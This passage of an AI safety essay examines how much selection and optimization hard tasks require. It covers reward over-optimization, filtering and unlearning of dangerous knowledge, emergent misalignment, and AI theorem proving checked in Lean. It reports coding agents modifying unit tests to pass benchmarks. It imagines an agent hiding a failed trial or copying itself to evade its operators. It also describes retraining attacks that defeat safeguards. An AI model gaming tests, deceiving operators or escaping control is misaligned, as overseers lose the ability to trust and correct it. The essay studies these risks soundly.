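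Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reports the same pattern and offers an explanation. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success with one answer from 10.2% to 25.1%, but its coverage with 256 answers fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The losses were mostly on problems that the base model solved rarely, but often enough to succeed within 256 tries. Training drew answers in groups of eight per problem. If the model is right 1% of the time, all eight are wrong in 92% of groups, which leaves training almost nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's answers less varied, so the rare right answer may disappear before training rewards it. When Zhou kept the model close to its original behavior on problems where eight trial answers had all failed, success with one answer improved to 29.0% and coverage with 256 answers to 73.0%.

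If a model solves a task once in a million attempts, a group of eight attempts has about an eight-in-a-million chance of containing a success. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) points out that this kind of training can reinforce only what the model samples. On such a task, it has almost no successes to reinforce until something else makes solutions more common, such as practice on easier problems or a separate model that explores.

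Other results suggest that training can do more. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learned through reinforcement learning to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With up to 256 tries per problem, it solved 96.3% of them, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information over many steps. Its best of two attempts scored higher than the original model's best of sixteen. But in a small test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 percentage points with one answer per problem and lowered it with 64.

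The model's earlier training may explain some of this disagreement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning merely concentrated existing abilities when the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. When researchers applied it directly to a partly trained model, coverage improved whether the model gave one answer or 32. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes work suggesting that models learn basic skills from examples and then learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) separated two effects that ordinary training mixes. Making small models favor answers they already found likely helped only a little, whereas rewarding right answers could help a great deal.

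The term "new ability" is also ambiguous. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would contain the right answer after astronomically many tries. A more informative measure is how many bits of selection training saves at a realistic number of tries. In Zhou's experiment, one answer from the trained model matched 4 to 16 from the base model, a saving of 2 to 4 bits, but the saving disappeared by 256 answers. In *AuXSpec*, the trained model solved more with 8 answers than its starting model did with 256, a saving of more than 5 bits. For *KARL*, the saving was more than 3 bits.

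These savings are far below the 30 bits of the one-in-a-billion task. But they come from fairly small research runs, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result. Comparisons that stop at 16 or 256 answers also can't reveal a larger saving on problems the starting model never solves.

### What harder selection does to the real goal

The grader in most of these experiments was nearly perfect. Gao and colleagues studied an imperfect one. A large reward model played the part of human judges, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of its comparisons between answers. The researchers then selected harder and harder on a small model's score, which served as the stated goal, and tracked what the large model thought of the results. Its score rose at first, then peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, the curve closely followed

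true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Suppose the peak comes at 3 nats, or the best of about 50 answers. If the formula holds that far, the best of about 440,000 would be no better than a random answer. The researchers found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, or about 14 bits.

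Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A more capable language model did not make over-optimization noticeably worse. Performance peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger one gained less from selection because it started out better. In this experiment, the amount of selection that was safe depended on the quality of the score and hardly at all on the ability of the language model.

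The true score also rose and then fell under reinforcement learning, but training needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behavior. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model.

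In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge. They trained the smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable true score grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that each additional bit of useful selection about doubles the data required. By their upper bound, making full use of 30 bits of selection would take at least half a billion relevant comparisons.

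That theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of any other, so a reward model that generalizes well might need far less data than the theory predicts. Still, the predicted curve fit the experiments well. The result is evidence against relying on very strong selection with a score learned from human judgments.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a penalty on KL divergence solves the problem depends on how often the score is extremely wrong. If very large errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), loosening the penalty keeps improving the true results. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), a system can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the base model.

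For example, suppose one in a million of the base model's answers is worthless but mistakenly scores a million. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10,000 but diverges from the base model by only about 0.12 bits. The other 99% of its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of existing reward models looked light-tailed, but they warn that the errors of future reward sources may not be.

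Carey's quantilizers used much less selection, between 1 and 6.6 bits. The strictest one did well on the hopping robot because the demonstrations that leaned forward most also tended to move well. In the pinball game, stricter selection didn't even reliably raise the stated score. The quantilizers learned from a limited set of recorded games and reproduced only part of the selection.

### Selection in training and selection at use

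If training raises a model's success rate from one in a million to one in ten, picking out a successful output takes only about 3 bits of selection instead of about 20. Training has built the other 17 bits into the model, so an argument for the model's safety that counts only the 3 bits is incomplete.

Training could have made a harmful shortcut more common by the same factor, if the shortcut passes the test. Suppose the original model took the shortcut once in ten million tries. After training, it could appear in one answer in 100, and choosing the best of ten answers could raise that to about one in ten. This is about as bad as applying all 20 bits of selection when the model is used. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents taking this kind of shortcut by modifying unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

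The amount of feedback in training can also be very large. Each of Zhou's runs used grades on about two million answers. A pass/fail grade carries at most one bit of information, so the grades could have carried up to about two million bits about what the grader rewards, including its mistakes. Most grades carry much less than one bit, and bits of feedback aren't the same as bits of selection on a single answer. But picking the best of 256 answers when the model is used adds only 8 bits of selection.

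This supports the pessimists' claim that hard tasks take a lot of optimization in total, and it means that needing few bits of selection during use is weak evidence that a model is safe. It doesn't support their claim that the system must search forcefully while it works, since a model that gives the right answer in one of ten tries may be relying on trained habits. When selection moves into training, the danger depends mostly on what the training rewarded.

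Learning to predict human text trains a model to write what people would write, while reinforcement learning on results rewards whatever passes the test. Distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher model, so it can pass on the effects of the teacher's training. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

Their finding that training mostly concentrates existing abilities also does not show that a trained model stays close to its base model in other ways. They compared models' correct answers on test problems and did not look for new kinds of harm. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* notes that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward.

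One safety advantage of moving selection into training is that developers can test the finished model before using it. They would almost never see a shortcut that occurs once in ten million answers. If training makes it as common as one in 100, they have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in about 300 answers. Testing works only if the testers recognize the harm and the model behaves the same in testing as in use.

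## Whether dangerous abilities can be left out of a capable problem solver

Testing can reveal a harmful shortcut only after a model has learned it. Developers might do better to keep dangerous abilities out of the model, for example by building a system that is excellent at chemistry but can't design a nerve agent or deceive its operators.

A quantilizer's bound on the risk of catastrophe doubles with each bit of selection. If leaving out a dangerous ability makes catastrophes 1,000 times rarer and solutions no rarer, a designer can apply about 10 more bits of selection under the same bound. If solutions also become 1,000 times rarer, she needs those 10 bits to restore the old success rate, so she ends up with the same success rate and the same bound as before.

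### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky doubts that dangerous abilities can be separated so easily from useful ones. In his dialogue with Ngo, he said that anyone who trains a system to drive red cars gets one that can also drive blue cars, whether they want that or not. Steering and braking don't depend on a car's color, so leaving blue cars out of the training data doesn't prevent this. At most, developers can hope for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to.

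A system may never do some dangerous thing because it lacks the knowledge, such as the protocol for growing a certain virus, or because it lacks a skill, such as planning an experiment or predicting how a person will react to a message. It may also have both but be disposed not to use them that way. The argument about cars concerns skills and hardly applies to isolated facts, since someone who learns to drive in London doesn't also learn the streets of Lima.

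As evidence, Yudkowsky noted that the human brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and that people design cars and prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another. He also recalled a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in each field. GPT-3 later generalized even more broadly than Yudkowsky had predicted.

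Ngo thought GPT-3 also counted against Yudkowsky, because it could do many reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent. He added that evolution had optimized human brains very little for science, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but said people would overestimate the difference until they knew what the two abilities had in common. He admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what that was, which makes this part of his case hard for others to check.

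He thought that an AI designing nanotechnology would be less dangerous than one writing AI code or modeling human psychology in great detail. He expected the first workable alignment method to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about unnecessary topics close to dangerous inventions. So he too would leave out as much as possible, but he expected what remained to be dangerous.

### An AI barred from modeling minds

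An older proposal would leave out the ability to model people in detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that understands materials and technology extremely well but may represent people only through a short list of simple, approved models. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command, and "behaviorist" alludes to the psychologists who avoided talking about what goes on inside the mind.

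An AI that can't predict its programmers in detail can't manipulate them very skillfully. If it also can't model AI minds, it will have more trouble improving itself. It would not run simulations of people so detailed that the simulations might be conscious. It could still be capable of some pivotal acts. According to the article, preventing an AI from modeling minds in detail is one of the few restrictions that might make it safer without making it useless.

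Enforcing the restriction would be difficult. The AI would need to reliably notice whenever it was modeling a person, including when it was modeling something that people partly affect, such as hospitals, markets and most other things anyone would want it to understand. Its operators could instead approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it, but they could hardly keep up if it made a request every second. The restriction would also rule out several obvious ways for the AI to help with alignment, which requires thinking about minds.

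In a comment on the Arbital article, Paul Christiano wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that they would gain much, because if an AI is under control only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and it will probably cause trouble in another way. That is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone, though it could still be worth having as a second line of defense.

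The proposal looks harder to carry out now than when Arbital published it, because language models learn by predicting what people will write next, which is already a way of modeling people. Almost all of their training text also contains some evidence of how people think.

### Filtering out facts

Leaving out facts has worked much better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with dangerous biology removed. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. Under the stricter filter, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main dataset. Under the weaker filter, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents for the last phase of training and kept those it rated harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used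 for training.

The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

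O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such an attack, while the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

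But the filtered models still did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Filtering had removed the dangerous facts but not the ability to read about biology and draw conclusions. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, but no defense withstood an attack that combined the abstracts with further training.

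In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field and tried to preserve the neighboring field of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with only about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, got slightly worse at biology and was not noticeably worse in other subjects.

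Developers of commercial models have reported smaller effects. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, as described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for its open-weights model, gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test that found this filtering ineffective. Outsiders can't easily tell why the results differ, because companies rarely disclose how much they filtered.

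Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction between broad fields and narrower behaviors. A niche topic shares most of its content with the material around it, so a model may need only a little more training to learn what was left out. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences and released in 2025, is a likely example. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and people, out of its training data, and it predicted the sequences of such viruses poorly. Other researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training it on viral genomes.

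#### Removable knowledge

Some researchers let the model learn the dangerous material but confine it to a part they can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own small group of artificial neurons. Training on text about that subject mostly changes those neurons. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate groups for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Deleting a group worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the model resisted later training on malicious data about as well as one trained on filtered data.

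*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an earlier version of the idea on models of at most 254 million parameters, with Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles as the forbidden subjects. Roland and colleagues used models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that, on the forbidden subject, larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. The larger models were still better at that subject than the smaller ones.

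That qualification matters because a model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of how it compares with an unfiltered model. A model with a 7,000-fold handicap could still do whatever an unfiltered model could do with 1/7,000 of the training, and that level rises as training grows. The handicap also grew with model size in both sets of experiments, and nobody has shown which effect is stronger in the largest models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

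### Unlearning after training

Removing knowledge from a finished model would be cheaper than training a new one, but attempts so far have mostly just hidden the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) surveys this work and describes an attack by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had undergone an unlearning method called RMU. Training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Those examples couldn't have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been there.

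Direct comparisons also found that unlearning is easier to reverse than filtering. After unlearning with RMU, Rathi and Radford's largest model needed about one-thirteenth as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after their strictest filter. When Roland and colleagues trained a model on malicious data after unlearning with a different method, MaxEnt, it recovered nearly all of its lost performance.

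Newer methods do somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that consistently left less knowledge to recover on tests of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), researchers made a model forget certain visual facts, then retrained it on a fifth of them, which raised its accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%. Retraining on more data restored more of the knowledge. The method in *BLADE* (2026) was far better than its rivals at making a model forget a small set of invented facts, but one pass of retraining on those facts still undid some of the forgetting. A developer who needs to be sure that a model lacks some knowledge therefore has to plan for it before training begins.

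### Skills and habits that spread

Skills are harder to exclude because a model can learn them from many sources. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from a few stray phrases in documents that nobody would have classified as material for teaching French. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can similarly arise from text that passes every filter.

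Training on mathematics can also improve performance elsewhere. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. But when the researchers trained one model on mathematics problems alone, reinforcement learning made it better in other fields, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse. So the skills overlap, as Yudkowsky expected, but much less than the skills of driving red cars and blue cars do.

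The clearest evidence of entanglement concerns models' willingness to do harm rather than their ability. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the misalignment apparently spread because the first set of examples implied harmful intent.

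This is a problem for anyone who trains a model to misbehave in one narrow way, whether on purpose or by accident with a flawed grader. But the experiment did not give the model any new skills. If a model's conduct depends on something as general as implied intent, good conduct might also spread from narrow training.

Filtering has also been less reliable for removing harmful behavior than for removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which filtering toxic and harmful text out of the training data sometimes made models easier to trick into misbehaving. They suggest that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because only a small share of documents contain them, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model may even need some exposure to harmful behavior to recognize and avoid it.

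Chen and colleagues propose filtering documents about how AIs could scheme, deceive or sabotage out of training data. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, this could keep a model from learning specific tricks, such as how to exploit the weaknesses of a particular monitoring system. But the model could still learn the idea of deception from almost any novel.

### What a dangerous plan needs

How much filtering helps depends on who is making the plan. A person who wants to build a biological weapon with a model's help already has the goal and can do some of the planning. They lack expert knowledge, which filtering removes from the model. An attacker could download a filtered model and retrain it, but suitable data may be expensive. The dataset and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make.

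The argument about dangerous optimization mainly concerns AI systems that cause harm while pursuing their own goals. Suppose an agent running a long cancer project starts working around its operators, perhaps by hiding a failed trial or copying itself to another computer. To do this, it needs to plan, use computers and predict how people will react, but it doesn't need virology. It needs the same skills to recruit patients and coordinate laboratories, so no filter could remove them without leaving the agent unable to do its job.

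The tests with scientific abstracts suggest that an agent with these skills can also look up some of the facts it lacks. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' method, one commenter asked whether leaving out knowledge would still help once models could work it out again. The reply was that it would, because the model would first have to take in a great deal of material, which uses computing power and gives the developer a chance to notice. This is a good answer for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one that anyone can download.

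Leaving out facts also gives less protection when there are many ways to do harm. Suppose a model could cause a catastrophe in 100 equally likely ways and a filter blocks 90 of them. The catastrophe rate falls by a factor of ten, which offsets only about 3 more bits of selection. To offset 10 more bits, the filter would have to remove 99.9% of the probability of catastrophe. If the system is searching for a way around its operators, rather than causing harm by accident, it will tend to find one of the ways that remain.

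Filtering therefore protects well against misuse but only weakly against an agent that plans over long periods. Leaving out skills may be practical for systems between these cases, which do difficult technical work but don't need to deal with people.

### Narrow systems and the people around them

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which was one of the hardest problems in biology. It contains no model of its operators, and nobody had to remove one, because protein sequences and structures contain no information about people. Ngo made the broader point that AI systems had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected them to need. Programs that prove theorems may be another example.

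These systems show that very good performance on a hard problem doesn't always come with a general ability to plan. But even in a narrow field, the same ability can be both useful and dangerous. For example, chemists want a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous so they can avoid them, but anyone can reverse its ranking to get a list of poisons. The developers can't remove the dangerous ability without losing the useful one, so they have to control who uses the model.

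A narrow system solves only part of a larger problem. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, but knowing the shape doesn't tell researchers whether blocking the protein would help patients. They still have to choose the protein, find a molecule that binds to it, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and run clinical trials. AlphaFold made one step much faster, and people supplied the general reasoning for the rest. This arrangement is fairly safe, but the work can go only as fast as people can do their part.

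Developers who want to go faster can replace the researchers with a general AI that uses the narrow tools. This brings back the problem of red and blue cars, because the general AI now needs to plan and to understand people. The tools may still reduce how much it has to search. If AlphaFold supplies the protein's shape and another program proposes ten good molecules, the general AI needs about 3 bits to choose the best one. Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a scientist AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals would give this role to a general reasoner without making it an agent. It would still have many of the skills a dangerous planner needs, so its safety would depend on whether it ever used them for its own goals.

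## What machine mathematics shows about strong search over checkable outputs

Even a system with every skill a dangerous planner needs may be safe to use if people can fully check what it produces. Proofs are the clearest case. A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks every logical step. Such a proof is a *formal artifact*, an output that a program can check completely against a written specification. For a proof, the specification is the theorem's statement and the axioms the proof may use. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever system found the proof.

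Proof checking removes much of the usual worry about strong search. Selection is dangerous when two options that score equally well can differ in hidden harm. People discard any proof the checker rejects, and they need the rest only to be valid. If they use a proof only to learn that the theorem is true, any two valid proofs have the same effect on the world, so it doesn't matter whether finding one took 3 bits of selection or 300.

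Suppose operators run a prover on a sealed computer and release only a verdict: proved, disproved or unresolved. The system can send at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per problem, and it can't report a proof it hasn't found. A full proof can carry much more information, because the system could in principle hide a message in its choice among many valid proofs.

Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that every AI output has effects in the world, even on tasks people call intellectual. A proof affects the world through what people do with it. A valid proof that a widely used cipher is easy to break could do great harm, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the fields in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has produced new results. But that harm would come from the answer to the question people asked, so a gentler search that found the same answer would cause it too.

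### The ABC concession

In his dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that his view ruled out very little. He said that if proving theorems were enough for a pivotal act, without having to explain them to people, theorem proving would immediately become the obvious line of research, although he wouldn't know how to build the AI safely.

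He then imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. People could try to build a "shallow mind" that learned a vast number of simple proof patterns by setting itself problems. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, but its huge memory and deep search might be enough to find a proof. Yudkowsky called this a plausible though not certain way to save the world.

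The aliens' offer is hypothetical, and Yudkowsky denied that producing such a proof had any significant overlap with helping to solve alignment. He also limited his concession to an AI with the general ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, which he thought would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

Ngo thought an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human, and understand mathematics more deeply, without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky thought this skill was more likely than Ngo supposed to carry over to other things, including manipulating people, much as skill at driving red cars carries over to cars of other colors.

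### How AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve search

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, is close to the machine in Yudkowsky's concession. It combines a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Given the goals left to prove in an unfinished Lean proof, AlphaProof's network proposes next steps and estimates how promising each resulting position is. A tree search explores the best ones, and Lean rejects every invalid step. The network then trains on the successful proofs, which improves its later proposals. For a very hard problem, the system also trains on many variations it generates before returning to the original. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean.

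AlphaEvolve, which the same company announced in 2025, searches for programs instead of proofs. It keeps a collection of candidate programs and has a language model propose changes to them. An evaluator written by people runs and scores each new program, and the high scorers become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve used this process to find a method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record. Anyone can check the method by working through the algebra.

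Some evaluators are less complete. For example, an evaluator might test whether a curve stays above zero by checking it at 1,000 points. A strong search may then return a curve that passes the test but dips below zero between two of those points. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centers, using a simulation of past workloads as the evaluator. A good score in the simulation is evidence that the method will work well in the real data centers, but doesn't prove it.

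### Open problems on a fixed budget

By 2026, companies were announcing AI solutions to open problems every few weeks, usually without disclosing how many problems the systems had failed to solve. FrontierMath, an earlier benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, mostly tests whether a model can reach answers that mathematicians already know, even at its hardest level, Tier 4. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a stricter test of 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing problems. All were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult.

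A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, in one attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while the four other models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, resolved none. At that rate, each solution costs about $10,000.

In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more, including the first problem on Bloom's list, which dates from 1931. It asks how small the largest number in a set of whole numbers can be, for a given number of members, if no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and Erdős guessed that no set could improve on them by more than a constant factor, but Astra found sets that do. All these attempts together cost more than $220,000.

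These results also show that little of the search consisted of choosing among finished attempts. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It resolved the 1931 problem in two of four attempts, or 1 bit of selection, and each of the remaining two in one of three, or about 1.6 bits. The rest of the optimization went into training and into the attempts themselves, where the model worked for hours, trying ideas and running code. For most of the conjectures that Astra didn't resolve, Adamczewski and Bloom made two to five attempts, far too few to distinguish a success rate of one in ten from one in a billion.

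Other solutions soon followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them through a single OpenAI release.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, written by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model got publishable results on about one in eleven.

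How much of this people can trust depends heavily on which results have Lean proofs. About 42% of the main results do, according to repository figures reported in late November in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The best known is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the day after the release, says that this proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it, or almost any of the others.

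The manuscripts without Lean proofs are ordinary arguments that somebody has to read and check. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most results to be right or fixable but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

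Later in October, OpenAI also announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, OpenAI had a Lean version of each a day after the model produced the proof, and three specialists agreed to lead an outside review of the disproof. A third result concerned the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

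There is strong evidence that the model can prove theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, but the evidence for the release as a whole is much weaker. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of success because it counts machine-checked theorems together with claims that may take people months to read.

### The provers turned out to be generalists

Ngo and Yudkowsky both discussed systems that could do mathematics and perhaps some other science. But GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that also writes prose and operates computers. In Epoch's test it could run commands, edit files and delegate work to copies of itself. OpenAI calls the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts an "internal frontier model" and says it evaluates such models on other sciences too, which suggests that this one is also general-purpose.

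The trend was visible in 2025, when an OpenAI model did very well on that year's olympiad problems. A post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) noted that the model had used no tools, not even Lean, and called its method completely general. OpenAI's models also seem to have found many of the 2026 proofs first and put them into Lean afterward. AlphaProof relies on the checker to guide each step of its search, whereas these systems needed it mostly to certify the result.

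Ngo was right that AI could become better than human experts at proving some very hard theorems before it became able, or inclined, to take over the world. But the proofs give little support to his further idea that such a system would have no goals about real-world outcomes, because a system with such goals could write the same proofs. Evidence on this has to come from how general agents behave outside mathematics.

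Yudkowsky's concession also only partly fits the record. Enormous search did produce proofs beyond human reach, and the proofs themselves harmed no one. But the most successful provers were generalists, not the shallow specialists he had in mind. Their other abilities are consistent with his view that deep mathematical ability overlaps with other abilities, but don't prove it, because their developers trained them on nearly everything. People can't assume that a system is harmless because its task is to prove theorems. With a generalist, safety has to come from the checker and from the computer that confines the search.

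### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is what people meant. The same problem arises when an AI writes a program and a proof that the program is correct.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts its transplant waiting list from most to least urgent. Its specification requires that no patient on the output list be less urgent than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no patients in the wrong order, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. An AI searching for the fastest program that met the specification would find this one.

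The hospital could add that the output must be as long as the input. A program could then fill the list with copies of the first patient, which would count as sorted because every entry is equally urgent. So the hospital requires every patient to appear exactly as many times as in the input, usually once. The program now has to sort the patients, but three equally urgent patients can appear in six different orders, and all six meet the specification. A program that breaks ties alphabetically would put Ms. Young behind Mr. Adams whenever they are equally urgent, even if she had been on the list for a year longer. The verified software has this hidden flaw because the hospital never specified that waiting time should decide ties.

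*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an AI that translates pen-and-paper theorems into Lean. The instructions list a proof that compiles but is "semantically wrong, vacuous, or trivially true" as the number one failure. The AI must not weaken a hypothesis, assume something impossible so that anything follows, or build the conclusion into a definition. If it gets stuck, it should leave the true statement in place and mark the missing proof with "sorry", Lean's placeholder.

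These shortcuts matter more as search gets stronger. A proof that exploits an assumption nothing can satisfy may take one line, while a proof of the intended theorem takes thousands, so a system that tries many routes will usually find the shortcut first. People can fix a bad statement once they notice it, but the only sign of the problem in a strong search is that it succeeds sooner than expected.

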